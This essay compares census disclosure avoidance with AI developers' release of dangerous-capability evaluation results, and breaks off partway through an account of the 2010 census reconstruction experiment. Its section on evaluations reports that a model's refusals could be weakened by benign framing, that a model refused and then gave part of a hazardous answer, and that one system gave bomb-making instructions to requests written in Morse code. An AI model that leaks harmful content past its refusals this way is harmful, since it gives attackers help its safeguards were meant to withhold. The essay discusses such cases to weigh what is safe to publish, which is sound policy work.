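# Releasing AI Evaluation Results and Model Access to Outsiders While Limiting Hazard: What Statistical Agencies' Experience Shows

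## The trade-off that statistical agencies and AI developers share

A statistical agency collects facts about people and businesses under a promise of confidentiality, then publishes figures based on them. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, then publishes some of the results. Both must choose how much detail to release and who may see it. More detail usually makes a release more useful to honest readers (statisticians call this *utility*), but it also gives dishonest or merely nosy readers more information to exploit. A *disclosure* occurs when someone learns something protected from a release, and *disclosure avoidance* is the general name for the methods an agency applies before publication to prevent this. The US Census Bureau has used such methods in some form since at least 1930,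 whereas AI developers have a few years' experience with the same trade-off.

### A census block and a virology score

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) gives a simple example of improper disclosure, in which the Census Bureau accurately reports that the two residents of a census block have an average age of 35. A census block is the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes counts. A resident who is 32 can work out from the average that the other is 38, while a stranger with the same table learns only that their ages add up to 70. How much a figure reveals depends on what its reader already knows, which the agency cannot control.

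Real blocks can be this small. Garfinkel and colleagues counted 1,539,183 blocks with between one and seven residents in 2010, about a quarter of the 6.2 million inhabited blocks reported in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). There are still good reasons to publish at this scale. States use the figures to redraw voting districts, and the Department of Justice uses block-by-block counts by race to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The federal government also uses census results to help distribute more than $675 billion in funds.

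In a model report, a developer or an outside tester sets out the results of safety tests on an AI model. For example, in April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had eight days with two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, much of it troubleshooting experiments. That score was higher than that of any human expert who had taken the test.

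An official or a biosecurity researcher learns from that number that a product about to go on sale can troubleshoot virus experiments at expert level, and can ask what the company has done about it. A would-be attacker learns that the model is worth consulting. The score alone doesn't help the attacker much beyond that, but the surrounding detail might. SecureBio also reported that its testers could sometimes weaken the model's refusals by giving a request a benign framing, and that the model sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer anyway. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, says that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. People judging the safeguards need these details, which are also useful to people trying to get round them.

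The two cases differ in some ways. On the two-person block, one subtraction completes the disclosure. To cause harm, a reader of the virology score would still need access to the model, a way past its remaining safeguards, laboratory skill and materials. An agency can also list the facts it has to protect, because they are in its own files, whereas a developer is trying to protect against uses of its model that nobody may have thought of yet.

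### From tables back to people

Agencies publish data in two main forms, microdata and tables. *Microdata* have one row per person, household or business, such as "female, 36, Black, married." Tables hold only counts, averages and other summaries of many rows. For about half a century agencies guarded microdata much more closely than tables because they assumed that combining people's data hid the individuals. For the 2010 census, as Abowd and colleagues describe, the Bureau limited its public microdata to a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Its tables covered areas as small as a single block and contained more than 150 billion figures.

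The weakness in that assumption is *reconstruction*, which means working back from published totals to the records behind them. Garfinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented block of seven people. Three of them are male, with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. Their ages must therefore total 132, and since the middle age is 30, the other two must add up to 102. Garfinkel and colleagues count only 30 combinations that fit. The rest of the block's table, on sex, race and marital status, rules out 29 of these and leaves ages 18, 30 and 84, even though the imaginary agency has withheld every figure that describes only one or two people. Census Bureau staff later ran this kind of attack on the real 2010 tables.

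*Reidentification* attaches a name to a reconstructed record, usually by matching the record against a list that includes names. *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019) describes how researchers identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by combining supposedly anonymous health insurance data with public voter rolls. Matching works because ordinary combinations of facts are rarer than one would guess. One region of the Netherlands had 23,485 households made up of a father, a mother and two children, and knowing only the four ages and the sexes of the children was enough to single out 68% of these households, according to the National Research Council's *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993). In the United States in 2010, about 57% of people were the only person on their block with their combination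 of sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021).

For the Census Bureau, preventing this is a legal duty under Title 13 of the US Code. Section 9, reproduced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, bars staff from using what people tell them for anything but statistics. They also may not publish anything "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified, or let anyone other than sworn staff examine individual returns. Under section 214, wrongful disclosure carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. But the Bureau must also publish, and, as McKenna and Haubach point out, the laws give no indication of how to balance the two duties. The Bureau also has a practical reason to protect confidentiality, because people who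 expect a leak are less likely to answer the next census.

The rules for AI developers are newer and less settled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

### Change the data or choose the readers

In 1993, the National Research Council grouped the agencies' options into two kinds. With *restricted data*, the agency removes or alters some of the content and then lets anyone have the result. With *restricted access*, it leaves the data closer to their original state but sets conditions on who may use them, for what purpose and where. The more an agency alters a file, the less it needs to worry about who reads it. Neither approach is enough alone, because some files need so much alteration that they become useless for research, and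 some access conditions are so strict that legitimate researchers can't meet them in practice.

There are five common ways to restrict the data. Suppose a block has 15 residents, 14 White and one Asian, and the Asian resident lives alone.

| Method | What the agency does | What readers of the table might see |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishes less detail, by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | White 15, Asian 4 (one Census Bureau rule turns 1 to 7 into 4 and rounds larger numbers to the nearest 5) |
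| Suppression | Leaves a figure out | White 14, Asian "D" for withheld |
| Swapping | Exchanges some records between places before making the tables | White 15, Asian 0, with one more Asian resident in a block nearby |
| Noise infusion | Changes the data or the published figures by random amounts | White 13, Asian 3 |
| Synthetic data | Replaces real values with values drawn from a statistical model | White 15, Asian 0, with no change to any other block |

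If the agency suppresses the 1 but still prints the 14 and the total of 15, any reader can recover the 1 by subtraction. The agency therefore has to withhold a second figure too, which statisticians call complementary suppression. McKenna and Haubach consider it practically impossible to choose these extra figures correctly by hand in a large set of overlapping tables. The names of the methods in the table also overlap somewhat in official use. The Census Bureau describes swapping as a form of noise infusion, and a US government order of June 2026 counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion.

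The Census Bureau provides restricted access through research data centers, of which it had 25 in 2019. To use one, a researcher submits a proposal describing the study, the files it needs and the results it would publish. Successful applicants swear a lifelong oath to protect what they see. They work on confidential microdata inside the center, and an official checks every result before it leaves. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* describes a standard application process that the Bureau and other federal statistical agencies use for such requests.

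### From public posting to differential privacy

The first US census, in 1790, was not confidential. The law required officials to post the returns in a public place so that people could check their own entries, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's history of census confidentiality. By 1930, the Bureau had stopped publishing small-area data because it had no way to disguise identities at that level (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats*, 2020). From the 1950s, computers allowed it to produce many more tables for many more places, and the risk of revealing identities rose with the output.

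In 1970 the Bureau began suppressing whole tables. It withheld those that covered fewer than five households, and it broke characteristics down by race only where each reported race had at least five people. The published figures were accurate, but users of the 1980 census were unhappy that so many others were withheld. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which let it publish figures it would previously have withheld. It exchanged the records of households that stood out from their neighbours with those of similar households elsewhere, and it kept the rate and the exact rules secret. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* mentions a well-known example from 2010, when the Bureau swapped the data for a White husband and wife living on Liberty Island, New York, with the data for an Asian household elsewhere.

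For 2020 the Bureau moved to *differential privacy*, a framework that the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probabilities of what the agency publishes. The agency meets the limit by adding random noise to its figures. A number called the *privacy-loss budget* determines how much noise it adds, and a smaller budget means more noise and more protection. Unlike the swapping rules, the method doesn't depend on secrecy, so the Bureau could publish the budget it chose.

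### What developers test and who wants to know

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The most common form is the *benchmark*, a scored set of fixed questions or tasks, such as the virology test. In cybersecurity, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 39% of the hard challenges on a benchmark of attacks against real software and hardware, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but they don't directly measure how much a person with bad intentions would gain from using a model.

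In *red-teaming*, experts probe the model freely for problems. For the GPT-5.5 tests, three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours conversing with the model. Red-teamers can find things that nobody thought to write a question about, but their findings depend heavily on who is asking.

An *uplift study* comes closest to testing the real worry. It is a controlled experiment that measures *uplift*, which is how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than without it. If 30% of a group using only the internet passed a test and 45% of a group using a model did, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. In an early example from the *GPT-4o* report, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with only the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version trained not to refuse.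 Anthropic used all three forms of evaluation in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, with expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests.

Different readers need different things from evaluation results. The public mostly needs the conclusion and some reason to believe it. Academics need enough detail to check the method, which they often don't get. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that model reports generally gave few examples of test questions and little detail on how testers had drawn out the model's best performance. Specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Irregular need access to the model itself, preferably before release. Governments need enough information to decide whether to prepare for a threat or regulate it.

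Though they are rivals, the major laboratories share the virology test with one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to *Biological weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks such scores. But Anthropic also restricted the use of its Fable 5 model for building competing frontier models, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on that model's report, interprets the restriction as at least partly commercial. So when a developer withholds something, outsiders can't always tell whether it is guarding against a hazard or a competitor.

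Unlike the Census Bureau, which has no stake in whether a block's average age is 35 or 45, an AI developer has a large stake in whether its model looks safe enough to sell. Readers therefore have more reason to check the developer's results.

### Redacted reports and controlled access

Developers and evaluators use both of the agencies' routes. Their closest equivalent to restricted data is the redacted report, since redaction is a form of suppression. When SecureBio quoted one of GPT-5.5's replies about protein design, it replaced the hazardous aim with "[dual-use objective]". (*Dual-use* knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends.) Readers can still see that the model refused and then gave much of the answer, but they don't learn what the task was. Anthropic also published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report.

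Coarsening also has a counterpart in AI evaluation. In its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sorts the model's chemical and biological abilities into bands. It places the model in CB-1, where it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but below CB-2, where it would functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A band like this is easy to publish but hard to check without the evidence behind it. Anthropic published many of the underlying results, which outsiders could then examine. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, the reviewers noted that, to their knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, and they urged Anthropic to develop new ones with third parties.

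In AI, the counterpart of restricted access is *structured access*, which lets outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. For example, when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days, OpenAI switched off its filter for biological content so that the testers could see more of what the model could do. Developers also have to choose how much of a model's internal workings to let such testers examine. Anthropic applies a version of the same idea to its customers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access Mythos directly.

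This arrangement burdens honest users, much as the National Research Council warned it would in the agencies' case. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that the earlier Fable 5 still sent dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work, so Anthropic proposed a trusted-access route for them.

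## Stating what must be protected, from whom, and what the release is for

Redaction and vetting work only if the publisher has already decided what to keep secret, who might want to learn it, and what honest readers need. Statisticians have spent decades developing terminology for these decisions.

### Three kinds of disclosure

US agencies commonly divide disclosures into three types, as set out in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*. An *identity disclosure* is a successful reidentification, like that of Governor Weld's medical records. An *attribute disclosure* occurs when a reader learns a sensitive fact about someone, with or without finding that person's record. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dataset showing that all ten 43-year-old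 Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer. Anyone who knows one of these men could learn his diagnosis from the dataset. An *inferential disclosure* occurs when a release lets a reader estimate something about a person more accurately than before. For instance, after a large study established the link between smoking and cancer, insurers could guess more about any smoker's health, including that of smokers who had never taken part.

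Agencies mostly try to prevent only identity and attribute disclosures. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, in *What types of disclosures can take place*, puts inferential disclosure outside the scope of disclosure control. Jarmin and colleagues explain that people publish data so that others can draw general conclusions from them, and an agency that treated every such conclusion as a breach could publish nothing. They admit that general conclusions can still do harm. If the Census Bureau learned that the main users of one of its products were foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate US elections, it would probably stop releasing the product, but they would call that a policy decision, separate from confidentiality.

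An AI developer worries mostly about general knowledge of this kind. Instructions for growing a virus, for example, can do harm without exposing anyone's record. A developer that withholds them is making the sort of policy decision that statisticians deliberately left out of their theory of confidentiality. The theory fits better when the developer has a fixed secret to keep, such as the answers to a test.

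### What an attacker could learn anyway

A release discloses information only if it tells a reader something they didn't already know. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition. Statisticians disagree about how to measure disclosure, and Jarmin and colleagues use a medical analogy to compare three approaches.

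*Absolute risk* is the chance that an attacker who has the release will get the secret right. A *prior-to-posterior* comparison measures how far the release changed the attacker's beliefs. A *counterfactual* comparison, which differential privacy uses, compares what the attacker can infer from the actual release with what the same attacker could have inferred if the agency had left out the target's record. In the smoking study, the insurer's new guess counts as a loss of privacy for every smoker under the prior-to-posterior comparison. It doesn't under the counterfactual comparison, because the study would have found the same link if any one participant had been left out.

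Jarmin and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual approach meets more of their requirements than the others do. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues defend the absolute measure in *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*. The two measures can give conflicting results. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) describes simulations in which relative risk was low while absolute risk stayed high. The simulations also suggested that an agency can tolerate a larger relative risk when absolute risk is very small.

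The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and raises a trained virologist's chance from 50% to 55%. The novice has the larger relative gain, but the virologist is the one to worry about. An uplift study measures the difference a model makes, so its readers also need to know how well people did without the model.

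Once a model is on sale, an attacker can experiment with it directly, so a report about the model needs its own baseline, which is what the attacker could do with the model alone. SecureBio's remark that a benign framing could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals would save such an attacker some trial and error, but a tested prompt that reliably defeated the safeguards would save much more.

Publishers often abuse this reasoning by arguing that the information is "already out there." Jarmin and colleagues imagine an agency that guards only against a company like Amazon, which already has the names, addresses and purchasing histories of much of the population. Publishing survey participants' addresses and spending habits would seem harmless against that attacker, but the participants' neighbours and data brokers would learn a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make a similar point about AI research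 in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, arguing that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They also reject the excuse that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could say that, so they suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

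### The risk-utility map

*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) develops a chart for comparing possible releases. Each version of a release is a point, with its usefulness on the horizontal axis and its disclosure risk on the vertical axis. Publishing nothing is at the bottom left, and publishing the original data is at the top right. The agency decides the highest risk it can tolerate, then looks for the most useful version within that limit.

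Duncan and colleagues drew one such map from an experiment with 64,998 housing survey records. The experimenters added random noise to the records, then used matching software to look for 771 households with unusual characteristics. Duncan and colleagues measured utility as the precision with which an honest user could estimate an average. This equals 1/(1 + λ²), where λ² is the variance of the noise divided by that of the original data. The data kept more than 99% of their utility with λ² at 0.0049, 81% at 0.2333, and only 10% at 9. At every noise level, the software correctly matched between 10% and 17% of the unusual households. Most of the noise therefore reduced utility while adding very little protection, and Duncan and colleagues saw little value in going beyond a λ² of about 0.2.

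Duncan and colleagues use the term *data snooper* for someone with legitimate access to a release who uses it against the agency's purposes. The term excludes hackers who break into the agency's computers. What the snooper already knows can determine whether adding noise protects the data. In a survey of part-time private school teachers, household incomes ran from $2,000 to $95,200, and Duncan and colleagues required that a snooper's estimate of a target's income be off by about $5,000 on average. A modest amount of noise was enough to protect the highest income, and the data kept 89% of their utility. No amount of noise could protect the lowest income, because the method replaced negative incomes with zero, so the published figure could never be more than $2,000 below the true one. Since an agency faces many snoopers at once, Duncan and colleagues advise it to consider the release from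 the snooper's point of view and protect against the worst case.

A map of risk against usefulness for a report on a model's biological abilities might include three users: a health official deciding whether to prepare for new threats, an academic checking the test, and an external evaluator comparing the results with its own. It might also include three attackers: a novice with an ordinary account, a trained biologist with bad intentions, and someone who sells ways past safeguards. Reporting only that the company tested the model carries little risk but is of little use. Adding the score, the human comparison and the test conditions makes the report much more useful to the official and the academic while barely increasing the risk from any attacker. An account of how the refusals failed helps the evaluator a lot, but it also helps the seller of workarounds. Full transcripts of successful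 laboratory troubleshooting would greatly increase the risk from the biologist while telling the official almost nothing new.

This map is much rougher than a statistical one. The housing experimenters could count correct matches because they had the original records. A developer has nothing comparable to check against, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. The developer can still rank possible releases, but any precise number on the vertical axis would be mostly guesswork.

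### What an AI release can endanger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for the harms that statisticians leave out. It defines an *information hazard* as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* can arise without specifics, because knowing that something is possible may be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards something dangerous, even if it is already public.

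An AI release can endanger at least five things.

| What is at stake | What could endanger it | Who might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on misuse | Working instructions, or methods that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities | People with harmful aims and some training |
| Safeguards | Prompts that got past the model's refusals | Users whom the model would otherwise refuse |
| Trade secrets | Details of training data and methods | Rival developers |
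| Test questions | Published questions and answers that end up in training data | Possibly nobody on purpose, but later models may score too well |
| Obscurity of a method | A report that singles out one route to harm as promising | Attackers who haven't yet chosen a method |

Some items create more than one hazard. Outsiders need to know how testers drew out a model's best performance, because a weak method can make a dangerous model look safe. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Leaked test questions create a different problem, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them without having the underlying skill. The test may then be worthless as evidence, even if none of its questions is dangerous.

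Attention is the easiest of the five to overlook. As Bostrom points out, there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find one that works. A report that ranks them by how much a model helps shortens that search. Conspicuous secrecy can have the same effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An attacker might likewise learn where to look from a heavily redacted passage about one technique.

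### Public hazard and commercial secrecy

Trade secrets belong in the table because developers have a legitimate interest in protecting them, but leaking them doesn't endanger the public as leaking a working recipe for a weapon would. Bostrom separates an *enemy hazard*, in which information strengthens someone who threatens us, from an *intellectual property hazard*, in which one firm's information strengthens its competitor. A developer can be tempted to present an intellectual property hazard as an enemy hazard, because keeping information from terrorists sounds like a better reason for secrecy than keeping it from competitors.

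Commercial and security reasons for withholding information can also overlap. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that information about training data helps evaluators infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but that sharing it increases both intellectual property and security risks. A developer could therefore give its reason for each omission instead of just calling the information sensitive. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator that builds no competing models should solve most of a commercial problem. If the problem is a public hazard, the developer should be able to name the attacker and explain what that person would gain beyond what they could already find.

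Some omissions protect only the developer's reputation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the example of publishing results only for the version of a model with its safeguards on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. It is hard to see what hazard a developer would avoid by leaving out the results for the version without them.

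### Where the comparison with a census holds and where it breaks

Much of the agencies' experience applies to AI developers. Neither an agency nor a developer can control what its readers already know or take back information it has released, and both face several kinds of attacker at once. Shevlane (2022) notes in *Structured Access*, a chapter on how developers might release AI systems, that recipients can easily pass information on and that a developer who regrets sharing it can't revoke it. But the comparison also has six problems.

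A census disclosure mostly harms the person the record describes. That person supplied the data under a promise of confidentiality, and the counterfactual baseline assumes that people could protect themselves by leaving the form blank. The victims of a bioweapon or a cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, and they have no record to leave out. The census approach does, however, apply directly to people in a model's training data. The National Academies note that an attacker may be able to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular person's data were used to train it.

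The severity of harm also matters more in AI than in official statistics. US law generally protects every answer a respondent gives, even a trivial one, so the Census Bureau can concentrate on whether a disclosure could happen. *Statistical disclosure risk* separates this *disclosure potential* from *disclosure harm* and argues that statistical science is better at assessing potential than harm. An AI developer must also consider how severe the harm could be, because most of the information a model can provide is innocuous, but a small part might help someone kill thousands of people.

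Census records are fixed, while a model answers new questions. Agencies have some experience with this harder case. Hundepool and colleagues discuss databases that answer one query after another, where the answers together mustn't reveal anyone's data. Jarmin and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a product that accurately supports arbitrarily many analyses is equivalent to the confidential data themselves. But those queries still draw on a finite file, whereas nobody has a list of everything a model can do. According to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, researchers discovered only after one AI system's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

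Adding noise works well for totals and badly for instructions. If an agency adds a few people to one block and removes a few from another, the errors tend to cancel out when a planner adds up a whole city. Random changes to a laboratory protocol don't cancel out, and they may ruin it for an honest student while an expert attacker spots and corrects them. Leaving steps out is not much better. Shevlane argues that selective disclosure suits facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but that no amount of "how to" information gives a reader enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. The problem is confined to instructions, and a developer can still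 round a test score or give a range.

Others may also rediscover an AI capability that a developer withholds. When OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own. In such cases secrecy delays others, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Census answers differ because an outsider can't reproduce them by doing better research, although a neighbour or a data broker might already know some of them.

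A statistical agency has a legal duty to publish as well as to protect. Bailie and Gong point out in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* that the Census Bureau publishes each state's population exactly as counted, even though exact figures can increase the risk of disclosure. The Constitution requires a count to divide seats in Congress among the states, and this purpose overrides the added risk. AI developers have more freedom not to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer that planned to inform governments about models with critical capabilities but kept discretion over what to tell them and made no commitment to publish its evaluation reports. A developer with an embarrassing result might benefit from publishing nothing, which for a statistical agency would be a failure to do its job.

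### Does disclosure help defenders more?

So far, we have treated help to attackers as a harm that honest readers' needs must justify. Many researchers object that openness makes people safer, because defenders can't prepare for attacks they haven't seen. In the dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. A team at the University of Washington responded to the same threat by building Grover, a model that writes fake news, and publishing its code. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own version, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that security through secrecy doesn't work.

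Shevlane and Dafoe trace these arguments to computer security, where they often hold. Attackers are fairly likely to find a software flaw without help. Once the vendor knows about the flaw, a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Vaccines for some viruses are very hard to develop, so information about how to make such a virus helps attackers more. The problem is even worse in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

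Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, whether defenders would have known about the problem without the publication, and whether an effective defence exists that people can easily adopt. They suspect that defence is often difficult in AI, because misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. However, they consider only effects on security, leaving out scientific progress and public accountability, which are among the main reasons for publishing a model report.

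Their questions have different answers for different parts of the same report. A prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model on the developer's own servers resembles a software flaw. The developer can try to fix it for everyone at once, so it makes sense to tell the developer first and publish later. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't force a fix on their copies. A laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus is closer to the pathogen case, and publishing it would do little to help defenders. The model's virology score differs from both, because a health official can act on the warning without seeing the protocol.

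## Testing a planned release by attacking it: the 2010 census experiment

A publisher that has listed its secrets and its likely attackers can still misjudge how much a release reveals. It can test its judgment by attacking its own release. Staff at the Census Bureau attacked the 2010 census tables several years after publishing them, and their results became the Bureau's main argument for adopting differential privacy in 2020. Critics replied that the attack had shown very little. Much of the dispute is about how well someone could have done just by guessing.

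### Why too many accurate answers give a database away

The attack rests on a result that the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a database in which each person has one secret, say, whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows enough about the people to tell them apart, but can't ask about anyone by name. The attacker can only ask how many people in a particular group have the disease, and each answer may be wrong by up to some amount, E.

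In Dinur and Nissim's simplest attack, the attacker asks how many people in each possible group are ill, and each answer is within E of the true count. The attacker then picks any list of who is ill and who is healthy that matches every answer to within E. This list can be wrong about at most 4E people. If it were wrong about more, either the ill people listed as healthy or the healthy people listed as ill would number more than 2E. The list's count for that group would then differ from the true count by more than 2E. But both counts are within E of the answer for that group, so they can't differ by more than 2E. With 100 people and answers that are off by up to 5, the list is right about at least 80 people.

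Nobody can ask about every group that can be drawn from 100 people, because there are 2^100 of them. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer questions, roughly in proportion to the number of people, and the attacker can choose the groups at random. A standard technique called linear programming then finds a list that fits the answers. But this attack needs more accurate answers. For n people, the errors must be well below √n, which for a database of a million people means well below 1,000, or 0.1% of the people in it.

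Larger errors do not necessarily make a database safe. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agency that discards half its records at random and scales up its answers from the rest. An attacker could only guess at the people in the discarded half, so a full reconstruction would fail, but the answers could still reveal everything about the people in the other half.

The theorem also doesn't prove that any particular set of census tables is dangerous. An agency publishes fixed tables rather than answering questions about random groups. For some kinds of question, such as simple histograms, it can also protect people with much smaller errors. To find out how revealing real tables are, someone has to try to reconstruct the records.

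### Rebuilding a block by hand

Abowd and colleagues use as an example a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, that had 16 residents in 2010. Four published tables are nearly enough to reconstruct all 16 records.

| Published table | What it gives for this block |
|---|---|
| Race | 4 White, 12 Black, nobody else |
| Hispanic origin | Nobody Hispanic |
| Sex by age, White and not Hispanic | One man aged 67–69, one woman aged 55–59, two women aged 70–74 |
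| Sex by age, Black | Males: one each aged 0–4, 15–17, 30–34, 45–49 and 55–59. Females: one each aged 18–19, 30–34, 35–39, 45–49 and 75–79, and two aged 55–59 |

The last two tables account for everyone, and the second shows that they are all non-Hispanic. A fifth table, which gives single years of age for young people, shows that the two boys are 1 and 17 and the youngest woman is 18. No other set of 16 records fits the tables. Suppose an attacker knows from another source that a 68-year-old man lives at an address on this block. He is the only man on the block aged 67 to 69, so the attacker learns the race and ethnicity on his record.

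Subtraction often reveals details that the tables omit. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, rebuild the records of 50 women aged 22 to 24 on a block in New York County. Of the 44 White women, 43 are not Hispanic, so one is. The tables show two Hispanic women in this age group. The second can't be one of the five Asian women, because nobody Asian on the block is Hispanic, so she must be the one remaining woman, whose race is listed as "Other".

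Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that, using only arithmetic, a few tables are enough to reconstruct the records of everyone in 88% of occupied blocks, with seven race categories instead of the 63 the Bureau's staff used. They meant this as a criticism of the Bureau, which had said that advances in technology had weakened its old protections. If they are right, that explanation looks weak, but the tables were even easier to attack than the Bureau's staff had claimed.

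### How the experiment worked

The experiment had two stages. In the first, Abowd and colleagues rebuilt records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in the census, Hispanic or not). They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, or about 5 billion of the more than 150 billion statistics. Software turned the tables for each area into equations and searched for a set of records that satisfied all of them.

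The software stopped at the first set of records that fitted the tables. That alone would prove little, because very different sets might produce the same tables. This was a common objection to the Bureau's early results, and *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) disputes the general claim that accurate statistics let an attacker rebuild a whole database. Abowd and colleagues therefore calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can establish this without seeing any confidential data. These blocks tend to be small, so their 97 million residents make up just under a third of the population. Across the whole country, no other solution could differ from the team's in more than 20.1% of records.

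More tables make the solutions more certain. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the tables on race, the number of people in blocks with a single solution fell by 14.3 million.

These results come with two qualifications. First, "exact" refers to 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year bands after that. When Abowd and colleagues compared their rebuilt records with the original census answers, 91.9% agreed on everything when age was matched by group, but only 46.6% did when it had to match exactly. Second, the tables came from a file in which the Bureau had already swapped some households, so an attacker could at best rebuild the swapped file. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that choosing that file as the target meant the Bureau didn't have to allow for the errors that swapping had introduced.

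In the second stage, which added names, Abowd and colleagues imagined an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates and wants to learn each person's race and ethnicity. The attacker looks for a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and copies the race and ethnicity from it. The staff then checked each inference against the person's own census answers.

They tried this with two lists. The first represented what a realistic attacker might have, and combined files that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 37.1% of its usable records agreed with the census on a person's identity, block, sex and age group. The second represented an attacker with excellent information, and used the identities, blocks, sexes and ages of 276 million people from the census itself.

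They also compared the attack with two ways of guessing. One always picks the most common combination of race and ethnicity on the block. The other picks a combination at random, weighted by how common each one is there. The table shows how often each method was right, first for everyone and then for the people most exposed to the attack.

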